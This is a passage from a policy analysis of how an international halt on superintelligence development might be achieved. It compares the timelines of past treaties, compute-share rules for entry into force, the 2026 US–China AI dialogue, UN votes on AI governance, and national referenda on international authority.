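| UN Charter | Aug 1944 | June 1945 | Oct 1945 | 10 months | 4 months | The five permanent Security Council members and a majority of the other signatories |
| IAEA Statute | Dec 1953 | Oct 1956 | July 1957 | 2 years 10 months | 9 months | 18 states, including three of Canada, France, the USSR, the UK and the US |
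| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Oct 1958 | July 1963 | Oct 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 2½ months | The US, the UK and the USSR |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Aug 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 2 years 10 months | 1 year 9 months | The US, the UK, the USSR and 40 others |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Jan 1994 | Sept 1996 | Not in force | 2 years 8 months | 30 years so far | 44 named states |
| Paris Agreement | Dec 2011 | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | 4 years | 11 months | 55 parties with 55% of emissions |
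| High Seas Treaty | Sept 2018 | June 2023 | Jan 2026 | 4 years 9 months | 2 years 7 months | 60 states |
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | May 2024 | Not by Sept 2025 | 2 years 1 month | At least 16 months | Five signatories, including three Council members |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Dec 2021 | May 2025 | Not in force | 3 years 5 months | 18 months so far | 60 states |

Only the UN Charter went from first talks to entry into force within two years, taking 14 months at the end of World War II. Four others (the IAEA Statute, both nuclear treaties of the 1960s and the Paris Agreement) took between three and a half and five years, with two of them about a month short of five. The High Seas Treaty took more than seven years, or longer if counted from the working group the UN General Assembly set up in 2004.

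Neither of the two most recent agreements is the kind of treaty an AI halt would need. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the US, the UK and the EU signed immediately. Under the convention, governments agree to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, though national security is largely exempt. The convention needed only five ratifications but had still not entered into force a year later. Governments may have had little reason to hurry, because ratifying such a mild convention would change little and they had already received most of the credit for signing.

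The Covid-19 pandemic killed millions of people and led to the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, but governments still missed their first deadline, May 2024, by a year. The World Health Assembly adopted the main text on 20 May 2025 but left the hardest issue, how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and who gets the vaccines made from them, to an annex. It asked negotiators to finish the annex for its May 2026 session, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. The text was therefore not fully settled in May 2025. The US left the talks in 2025.

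The pandemic case weakens the hope that a disaster would make an AI treaty quick. Covid-19 led governments to negotiate, but it did not settle the dispute between countries that supply pathogen samples and countries that make vaccines. Similarly, an AI accident would not by itself settle who gives up which chips.

### Who can hold up a treaty

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, has about 178 ratifications, several times the number that brought the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force. It has still not entered into force, because its text requires ratification by 44 named states, which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The US, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification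 in 2023.

The negotiators required every country on the list to ratify because a government giving up tests wanted to know that every country capable of building a bomb had given them up too. But India had already said it would not sign, and it objected to being named. The US Senate then rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. About fifty states had ratified by that time, so a rule requiring any forty would already have brought the treaty into force, but without the two governments whose tests mattered most to each other.

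The Paris Agreement set its threshold for entry into force by share of emissions instead of naming countries that had to ratify. It needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In the list of shares attached to the decision adopting the agreement, China had about 20 percent and the US about 18. Even those two together could not have blocked it, since the rest of the world produced 62 percent. If Russia had also refused, the remaining 54.5 percent would have fallen just short.

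For an AI treaty, the most obvious measure would be computing power. Suppose the US has 75 percent of the relevant chips, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. These are roughly the shares that Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2025 in its incomplete data on large AI clusters. The next table shows who could keep the treaty from taking effect under different rules.

| Rule for entry into force | Can the US block it alone? | Can China block it alone? | Can all other countries together block it? |
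| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US and China must both ratify | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parties holding 20% of computing power | No | No | No |
| Parties holding 55% | Yes | No | No |
| Parties holding 88% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parties holding 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the treaty copied the Paris Agreement's 55 percent threshold, the US could meet it alone, and other countries could not meet it without the US. The threshold would have to exceed 85 percent to give China a veto, and 90 percent to give the other 191 UN members a collective one. Above 90 percent, some small countries with big data centres might also get a veto. Vetoes held by individual countries have kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force.

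The treaty would also need rules for measuring each country's share. A data centre in the Gulf might hold chips owned by an American company and rented to a Chinese one, and the treaty would have to specify which country's share they count towards. Export controls could also change the shares. In the week of the November summit between Trump and Xi, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under a share rule, such controls would also reduce China's influence over the treaty. The Paris Agreement avoided that kind of manoeuvring by using emissions figures reported before its text was adopted, and an AI treaty could fix its shares in the same way.

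Scher and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that concentrating AI chips in a few countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. This makes a treaty faster and easier to run, but it does so by reducing the number of people whose governments have any leverage.

Adding a minimum number of states to the rule would help a little. If the treaty also needed 55 ratifications, at least 139 of the UN's 193 members would have to stay out to stop it. Kenya alone could not block it, but the US and China could no longer bring it into force by themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by three named powers and forty other states and took effect in 21 months, which looks like the best model for a halt. Naming China would give it a veto, but a treaty without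 China would have little point, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind.

### Does negotiation take the time?

All six treaties that entered into force took longer to negotiate than to ratify. The median time was about three years and five months to agree on a text, and ten months from then until the treaty took effect. Because these figures cover only treaties that entered into force, they don't show that governments can concentrate on drafting and expect the approvals to follow.

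This is true of the treaties that succeeded, which are a biased sample. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty took less time to negotiate than five of the six, but it still has not entered into force. An average waiting time can't include it, because its wait hasn't ended, so any such average understates the risk at the ratification stage.

Failed negotiations are even harder to see, because they leave no treaty to list. In June 1946 the US proposed an international authority that would own or control all potentially dangerous atomic activity. This proposal is probably the closest precedent for centralized AI governance. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections before the Americans gave up their bombs, and the proposal never became a treaty. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty either.

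The quick treaties were also ones that the main powers already wanted. The US, the Soviet Union, Britain and China had drafted most of the UN Charter before the other countries arrived in San Francisco. Smaller states objected to the veto it gave each permanent member, but they failed to remove it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restricted countries without nuclear weapons, while the US and the Soviet Union kept theirs and promised to negotiate about them. China and France, which had different views on who should run the nuclear order, did not join until 1992.

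Supporters of a fast AI agreement would most like to repeat the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but its quick conclusion followed five years of negotiation. The American, British and Soviet governments began talks in 1958 and got stuck on underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without on-site inspections. Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow would allow three. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled a text ten days later, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October. They finished so quickly because they left out underground tests, which continued for decades, and banned only the explosions that each side could detect from a distance.

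Training an AI model, like an underground nuclear test, can be hard to identify from outside, because it happens inside a building and can look much like ordinary computing. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of the verification methods they examined need years of research before use. They are more hopeful about simple methods, which could start immediately if governments let inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. One device they describe, a tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip to check what it is doing, could probably be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. A first treaty therefore need not wait for new technology, but it would depend on physical access, which Washington and Moscow could not agree on in 1963.

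A treaty to halt AI development would work badly if it limited only what satellites and public records could reveal. It would miss training spread over many modest data centres, which is how Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating government to train.

Agreeing on definitions would also take time. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024), which proposes a treaty body under the UN, lists training runs above 1,000 petaflop-days among the thresholds that define AGI development. That is about 9 × 10^22 operations, and OpenAI used more than three times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020. A treaty with that threshold would have classed GPT-3 as AGI. Negotiators can correct the figure, but every correction reopens the question of whose models it covers.

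Christoph allows two years for the legal framework and five to seven years before the organisation is fully operational. Two years would be faster than every treaty in the table except the Charter. The overall estimate is closer to the record, but it means the organisation would not be fully operational until after 2031.

Officials can draft a treaty in weeks when their governments want the same thing. Most of the time is spent waiting for governments to reach that point, either before the text is written or after. A halt would require the two leading powers to give up something that each now regards as the key to its security and wealth. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty involves a similar sacrifice for the nuclear powers, so it is a better guide to the halt's prospects than treaties that were completed quickly.

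### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The US and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during trade consultations in the US, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 and 26 September their governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

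The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical and very modest. The dialogue exists to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither government mentioned limits, inspections or a treaty. The White House's name for it, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, can mislead because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The Chinese statement used the term "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the summit closed, noted that it had ended without a formal agreement on AI.

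On 10 November Bessent described a slightly larger agenda. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would be the first substantive rule to come out of the talks, but it appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how the rule would work or who would check compliance. In the same interview, Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

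At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he then told a reporter he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Xi asked for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cites the Chinese state news agency. These positions could support shared testing standards, but they are far from support for a halt.

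Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the second round of the US–China AI dialogue was set for 27 November, and the two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), written for Chinese readers, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. The suggestion is sensible, but the talks are at such an early stage that neither government has agreed even to discuss obligations on developers.

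By the time Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in June 1963, they had been negotiating about nuclear tests for nearly five years. Supporters of a treaty can point out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty came only weeks after the hotline, but the US and China have not held comparable negotiations, so in the table's terms their talks have not begun.

### The four questions

A treaty binds only the states that join, and people take part in it only through their governments. Under an entry-into-force rule based on computing power, signatures from the US and China, which have a little over a fifth of the world's people, would cover most of its AI chips. Voters in small states would count most in the US, and no voter in China could affect the result. The computer scientist in Nairobi would have a say if Kenya's parliament had to approve the treaty, but that vote would not decide whether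 the treaty took effect, and the coalition intends to enforce the ban on non-members too.

Once in force, a ratified treaty binds its parties under international law, which a UN General Assembly resolution or a survey ordinarily cannot do. It would bind an AI lab in California only if Congress passed a law to that effect. The commitments the US and China have made to each other on AI so far would not need ratification, because neither government has presented them as binding.

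To meet the two-year deadline, a treaty would have to be in force by the end of 2028. If approval took the median of ten months, negotiators would need a text by about February 2028, roughly fifteen months from now. Drafting the UN Charter took ten months. But the whole period falls within Trump's term, and the Senate cannot make a president negotiate or ratify a treaty. A halt treaty by then would require Trump to change his mind, and it would probably take some event to make him do so.

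Five years is more realistic. At the median pace, governments would need to start formal talks by the autumn of 2027 to have a treaty in force by the end of 2031. Five of the nine treaties took effect within five years, although they were mostly easier for the great powers to accept. All but one of the older treaties in the table took effect within twenty years. The exception is again the one that required consent from every state with a relevant capability.

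**Can the public refuse or withdraw?** The public can sometimes do so through its representatives. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and that refusal has held for 27 years. Americans never voted on the treaty themselves, and few countries put treaties to a referendum. In China, the leadership can refuse a treaty, but the public cannot.

Governments usually find withdrawing from a treaty easier than refusing one. The Partial Test Ban and Non-Proliferation treaties let a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. US presidents have ended arms treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty limiting missile defences. This kind of exit would be dangerous for a halt on AI, because a government could prepare in secret, give notice and start a prohibited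 training run three months later. To stop this, drafters could lengthen the notice period or penalize withdrawal, but either change would also make it harder for a public to take back its consent.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its parties to meet after 25 years and decide whether it should continue, which let them reconsider the treaty without encouraging sudden withdrawals. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so they no longer have a set date for deciding again.

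## Votes in the United Nations

A UN vote on AI could involve nearly every government sooner than a new treaty could, because the UN already has 193 member states and its main bodies can vote on a text within weeks. The General Assembly, where every member votes, can mostly only make recommendations. The Security Council can bind every member, but it has only 15 seats, and five governments can each block its decisions.

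### What the General Assembly can do

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can discuss almost anything and make recommendations to governments. It can bind members only on the UN's own affairs, such as how much each must pay towards the budget. Even if the Assembly voted 190 to none for a halt to superintelligence, an American company could still lawfully start a training run.

Most resolutions need a simple majority of the states that vote yes or no, so abstentions don't count. Recommendations about international peace and security need a two-thirds majority. A call for a worldwide halt would probably need two-thirds as well, since its supporters justify it by the danger to everyone.

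The Assembly can also set up bodies to study a problem. Its first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission on atomic energy, and five months later the US presented the commission with its plan for an international atomic authority. The commission could debate the plan and report on it but could not overcome the Soviet refusal.

The Assembly has had more success at launching treaties, including some that powerful states opposed. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty at the Geneva conference that negotiated it, where every participant had to agree. Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 and opened it for signature but could not make India ratify it.

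In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35 to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons, over the objections of the US, Russia, Britain and France. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A majority of governments could negotiate a ban on superintelligence in the same way. The result would probably be a treaty in about four years, joined only by countries that were not building superintelligence.

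Assembly votes have mattered more when the leading powers already agreed. In October 1963, after the US and the Soviet Union had said they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit, the Assembly called on all states not to do so. The Outer Space Treaty made this binding four years later. The two countries also brought a draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Assembly and made modest changes while other governments debated it. The Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

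In a halt led by the US and China, the General Assembly would be most useful as a place for the other 191 governments to argue over the text, win some changes and say publicly whether they accepted it. Kenya, for example, could vote no, and the coalition could still deny it chips. But if the coalition lost the vote, it would find it much harder to claim that it was acting for the world.

### What the Security Council can do

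UN members promise in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and this duty overrides their other treaties. If the Council finds a threat to peace, it can order sanctions or authorize force. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and the US, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it by voting no.

For most of its history the Council used this power on particular countries and conflicts. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted resolution 1373, which ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and refuse them shelter. In April 2004, resolution 1540 ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Both votes were unanimous. In effect, the Council's 15 member governments had legislated for all UN members,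 and no national parliament had to ratify the resolutions.

Many governments disliked this. Before the vote on resolution 1540, dozens of countries outside the Council spoke at an open meeting, and India said it would not accept outside standards on matters under its own parliament's authority. The Council adopted the resolution anyway, and a year later India's parliament passed a law with many of the same requirements.

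The Council could similarly declare the uncontrolled pursuit of superintelligence a threat to peace, order every state to ban training runs above a set size, and send inspectors to check compliance. Kenya would then have to stop the computer scientist in Nairobi from doing the banned research, even if Kenya had no seat on the Council at the time of the vote.

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 required little of the permanent members that they did not already want. Resolution 1540 targeted terrorists and did not restrict the five powers' own arsenals. A halt on AI would stop leading companies in the US and China, and either government could veto it. The Council could therefore impose a halt on other countries without their ratifying it, but only after the US and China had reached the same agreement they would need for a treaty.

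The US Congress would still have to vote after a Security Council decision, because American courts will not enforce Council decisions, or most treaty duties, against private people without a law. A 1945 law lets the president enforce the Council's economic sanctions on dealings with foreign countries, but a ban on AI training runs inside the US would almost certainly need a new law.

Bypassing legislators can also make a deal fragile. In July 2015 the Security Council endorsed the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme six days after negotiators concluded it. Congress was still reviewing the agreement, and senators from both parties had asked the White House to wait. In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the US from the agreement, which neither house of Congress had approved.

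A Council order without an end date would create the opposite problem. Only a new resolution could repeal it, and any permanent member could veto the repeal. China could keep the halt in force even if every other government wanted to end it, and so could the US. With a sunset clause, any permanent member could instead end the halt by vetoing its renewal. That is a serious weakness in a measure that might have to last decades, but renewal would at least force governments to decide again.

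### The AI votes so far

The US led the Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024. According to the British newspaper Morning Star, 123 countries co-sponsored it, including China. It promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI whose benefits all countries could share. In July, China led a resolution on helping developing countries gain access to AI, which 140 countries supported, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither limited what anyone could build.

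In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly adopted the terms for both almost a year later, on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the EU welcomed the consensus at the meeting, and that the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility".

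Reaching consensus meant weakening the text. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, traces one provision through the drafts in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The June version planned for an Assembly resolution on AI governance. By July this had become a negotiated declaration. In the final text, the two chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will only consult governments in the hope of agreeing on "common understandings".

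The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and publishes a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. Both depend on existing UN budgets and voluntary contributions.

When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the US demanded a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with only the US and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian expert with links to a state-owned bank. The other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

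That objection does not fit well with what the Panel does. It cannot inspect a data centre or forbid anything, and its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in the first report. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. The Panel's report warned that reliable methods of controlling AI were lagging behind its abilities, and that by the time the evidence of danger was clear it might be too late to act. The October 2025 statement requires broad scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe to build. The Panel could tell governments whether that agreement exists, but under its present mandate it could not tell them to lift or keep a ban.

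The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, and the more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The US was represented only at working level, and sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) incorrectly describes the US as absent.

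In the months before the meeting, the organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta report that over half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Tanner and colleagues add that only governments ranked building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A vote in the Assembly would reflect only the governments' priorities. The Dialogue has no citizens' track so far, though one has been proposed.

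The co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas. Two of these, as quoted in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, were that AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks, and that unequal access to computing power, data and skills shapes who benefits. Hardly any government would dispute either. Aneja and Gupta complain that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. Its mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly can decide whether to continue the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact.

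The US and China are also building coalitions outside the UN. In June, 34 countries joined the US in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

The Security Council discussed AI in September. The American representative rejected global governance of AI and what he called shifting responsibility to international organizations, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). China called for limits and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view helped certain major powers try to keep their technological lead through monopoly. Trump told the UN that the US was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead.

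China has reasons besides safety to want limits on AI, since the leading country would give up the most. But the American position matters more for a UN halt. The United States is willing to discuss AI risks with China, in the dialogue announced that same month, but not to let the other 191 UN members vote on them.

### The November vote

On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Kommersant (2026), like other Russian outlets, reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, reports 47. The higher number is probably right, because it brings the total to 183 votes, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and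 dust storms. The full Assembly is due to vote in December, and the result should be similar because the committee also includes every member state.

| Date | Decision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe AI | Adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | Chinese-led resolution on access to AI | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the Panel and the Dialogue | Adopted without a vote |
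| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | Russian draft supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, in committee | 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions |

The November split was unusually close. The same committee passed the text on dust storms by 179 to 3, and a year earlier it approved one on consumer product safety by 171 to 2 (United Nations, 2025).

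The 57 no votes were not all votes against a UN role in AI. The draft's title was about supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, and in February the EU, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland had welcomed the Panel. In November Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed it properly. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. The US complained that the draft favoured certain technologies.

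Some governments that did not vote against the text also had reservations. Mexico voted yes but insisted that governments respect the existing mandates of the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for the poorest countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue.

According to Vedomosti, the draft stresses that a handful of companies and states should not monopolize AI. Seventy-nine governments, including China's, supported it. Both the halt treaty and Forethought's project would give a few governments control of the most advanced AI, so the countries that voted yes in November would probably raise this objection if either plan came before the Assembly.

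### What happened with autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for much longer than they have discussed superintelligence. The talks take place in Geneva under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can in effect hold up the talks.

The Assembly has tried to add pressure. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three opposed. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for the next resolution, and the US joined Russia in voting no. It was one of 63 texts the committee adopted that autumn, 49 of them by recorded vote (United Nations, 2025).

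The Geneva negotiators had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to finish. Instead, governments postponed the discussion of rules for AI weapons until 2028, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru. Supporters could now take the subject to the Assembly, as happened with the ban on nuclear weapons, and write a treaty by majority vote. Russia and the US would probably not join it.

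The comparison with autonomous weapons is discouraging for supporters of a halt on superintelligence. More than 150 governments agreed on that much narrower problem, and most of them were giving up little, yet the few that objected kept the talks going without result past the end of their mandate. Supporters might answer that superintelligence threatens the objectors too, whereas a country with better autonomous weapons can expect to gain from them. But they would first have to convince the objecting governments of the danger.

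### How many people a vote represents

Saint Kitts and Nevis, whose ambassador will co-chair the 2027 Dialogue, has about 47,000 people and India has 1.45 billion, but each has one vote in the General Assembly.

If all 193 members voted, a two-thirds majority would take 129 votes. The 129 least populous members, of which Chile is the largest, have about 710 million people, or roughly 9 percent of humanity, based on the UN's population estimates for 2024. They could pass a resolution over the opposition of the 64 most populous members. Blocking a resolution would take 65 votes, and the 65 least populous members have less than 1 percent of the world's people.

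The same calculation for the Security Council gives a larger minority. The five permanent members have about a quarter of the world's population. In 2026 they could reach the nine votes needed to pass a resolution by adding Bahrain, Latvia, Panama and Liberia, whose populations barely change that share.

| Vote | Governments needed | Smallest share of world population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds in the Assembly, with all members voting | 129 | 9% |
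| Blocking a two-thirds majority in the Assembly | 65 | Under 1% |
| Binding decision by the 2026 Security Council | 9 | 25% |
| Veto in the Security Council | 1 | Under 1% (Britain or France) |

The 129 smallest countries are unlikely to vote as a bloc, so these are extreme cases. The November vote is a more realistic example, though news reports name only some of the countries on each side. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted yes, according to Nakanune.ru (2026), and so did Mexico. Together with Russia and its four co-sponsors, they make up twelve countries with about 3.6 billion people, almost 45 percent of the world's population.

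The no side included Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland and Norway. If the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and all 27 EU members voted the way their speakers argued, at least 36 countries with about 1.1 billion people, or 13 percent of the world's population, voted no. Another 21 countries voted no. Even if they were the 21 most populous remaining countries, the no side would represent only about 3.2 billion people. So the governments that voted yes represented more people than those that voted no.

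India and China account for almost four-fifths of the 3.6 billion, which makes the total less impressive than it sounds. If India had voted no, the named countries voting no would have had more people than the remaining eleven on the other side. Of the twelve, only India, Brazil and Mexico had governments that voters could plausibly remove. Weighting Assembly votes by population would correct for the size of countries, but it would also give the Chinese government the weight of 1.4 billion people who cannot vote it out.

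The November vote would also have failed under the two-thirds rule. With 136 votes cast for or against, the draft would have needed 91, and it got 79.

### How UN votes answer the four questions

A vote in the UN General Assembly covers more countries than any other existing procedure. The largest gap in its coverage is Taiwan, which has no seat although its factories make most of the world's advanced chips. But hardly any government asks its parliament, let alone its voters, how to vote in the Assembly.

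Only a Security Council decision would bind states, and each would then have to pass whatever laws it needed to control its companies.

In principle, both the General Assembly and the Security Council can act within the two-year deadline. Governments took six months to get from the first outline of General Assembly resolution 79/325 to its adoption. Setting up the two bodies it created took longer. The Dialogue, which is only a forum for discussion, first met more than 21 months after the Global Digital Compact was adopted. The Security Council adopted resolution 1373 17 days after the September 11 attacks, and resolution 1540 seven months after George W. Bush called for it at the UN. But the Trump administration will hold the American veto in the Council throughout the two-year period.

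The General Assembly could produce a treaty by majority vote by the end of 2031 if it began within about a year and moved as fast as it did on the nuclear weapons ban. A halt would then have a legal text and a list of members, though the US would probably not be among them.

Over twenty years, General Assembly votes can acquire some legal force. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that resolutions can provide evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because most follow them and regard them as obligatory. However, a state that consistently objects while such a rule is forming is generally exempt from it. The American statements against UN governance of AI could one day count as such objections.

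The public cannot directly refuse a decision in either body. Governments can vote no, but a single no vote in the Assembly rarely changes the result. In the Council, any of the five permanent members can veto a decision, and seven of the ten elected members can together block one by leaving it short of nine votes. All other member states must obey what the Council decides. A country could in theory escape this obligation by leaving the UN, but the Charter has no rules for doing so. Only Indonesia has tried, announcing its withdrawal in January 1965 and returning by September 1966.

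## Referenda on international authority

In a referendum, voters decide a question themselves instead of leaving it to a parliament or diplomats. Nobody has ever held a worldwide referendum, so the evidence comes from countries, mostly in Europe, that asked their own voters whether to give power to an international body.

### National votes on joining and treaties

Switzerland has the strictest rules. Its constitution requires a vote before the country joins a collective security organisation or a supranational body like the EU, and the proposal must win a majority of both the voters and the 26 cantons (states). For most other treaties that involve joining an international organisation or contain important legal rules, 50,000 citizens can force a vote by signing a petition within 100 days. Swiss voters could therefore almost certainly decide whether their country joined the halt treaty.

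Swiss voters rejected UN membership in 1986, although the government and both houses of parliament wanted to join. The no vote was 75.7 percent, and every canton voted no. The Los Angeles Times, in *Swiss Decisively Spurn U.N. Membership*, reported a 70 percent no vote even in Geneva, which earned about $600 million a year from the UN's European headquarters. Opponents had argued that rivalry between East and West would compromise Swiss neutrality, according to the Associated Press' *Swiss choose to join U.N* (2002). After the Cold War, citizens collected signatures for a second vote, and in 2002 a majority of 54.6 percent agreed to join. The cantons split 12 to 11, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Frequently asked questions* (six small cantons count for half a vote each). About 250,000 more people voted yes than no, but Switzerland would have stayed out if one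 more canton had voted no.

Ireland holds referenda on EU treaties because the economist Raymond Crotty persuaded its Supreme Court in 1987 that the government could not ratify a European treaty limiting its control of foreign policy unless voters first amended the constitution. In France, President Jacques Chirac chose to hold a referendum on the EU's proposed constitution, though parliament could have approved it. The Dutch parliament organized an advisory vote on the same text, the first national referendum in the modern Netherlands.

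| Vote | Date | Result | Turnout | Time from decision to vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland, UN | March 1986 | 76% no | 50% | 15 months from parliament's approval |
| Switzerland, UN | March 2002 | 55% yes | 58% | 3½ years from the start of the petition |
| Ireland, Nice Treaty | June 2001 | 54% no | 35% | 3 months from signature |
| Ireland, Nice Treaty again | Oct 2002 | 63% yes | 49% | 16 months from the first vote |
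| Ireland, Lisbon Treaty | June 2008 | 53% no | 53% | 6 months from signature |
| Ireland, Lisbon Treaty again | Oct 2009 | 67% yes | 58% | 16 months from the first vote |
| France, EU constitution | May 2005 | 55% no | 69% | 10 months from Chirac's announcement |
| Netherlands, EU constitution | June 2005 | 62% no | 63% | 4 months from parliament's approval |

In 2003, nine of the ten countries about to join the EU held referenda on joining. Cyprus left the decision to its parliament. The last column of the next table counts from December 2002, when the candidates finished negotiating their terms.

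| Country | Date in 2003 | Yes | Turnout | Months from agreed terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malta | 8 March | 54% | 91% | 3 |
| Slovenia | 23 March | 90% | 60% | 3 |
| Hungary | 12 April | 84% | 46% | 4 |
| Lithuania | 10–11 May | 91% | 63% | 5 |
| Slovakia | 16–17 May | 94% | 52% | 5 |
| Poland | 7–8 June | 77% | 59% | 6 |
| Czech Republic | 13–14 June | 77% | 55% | 6 |
| Estonia | 14 September | 67% | 64% | 9 |
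| Latvia | 20 September | 67% | 72% | 9 |

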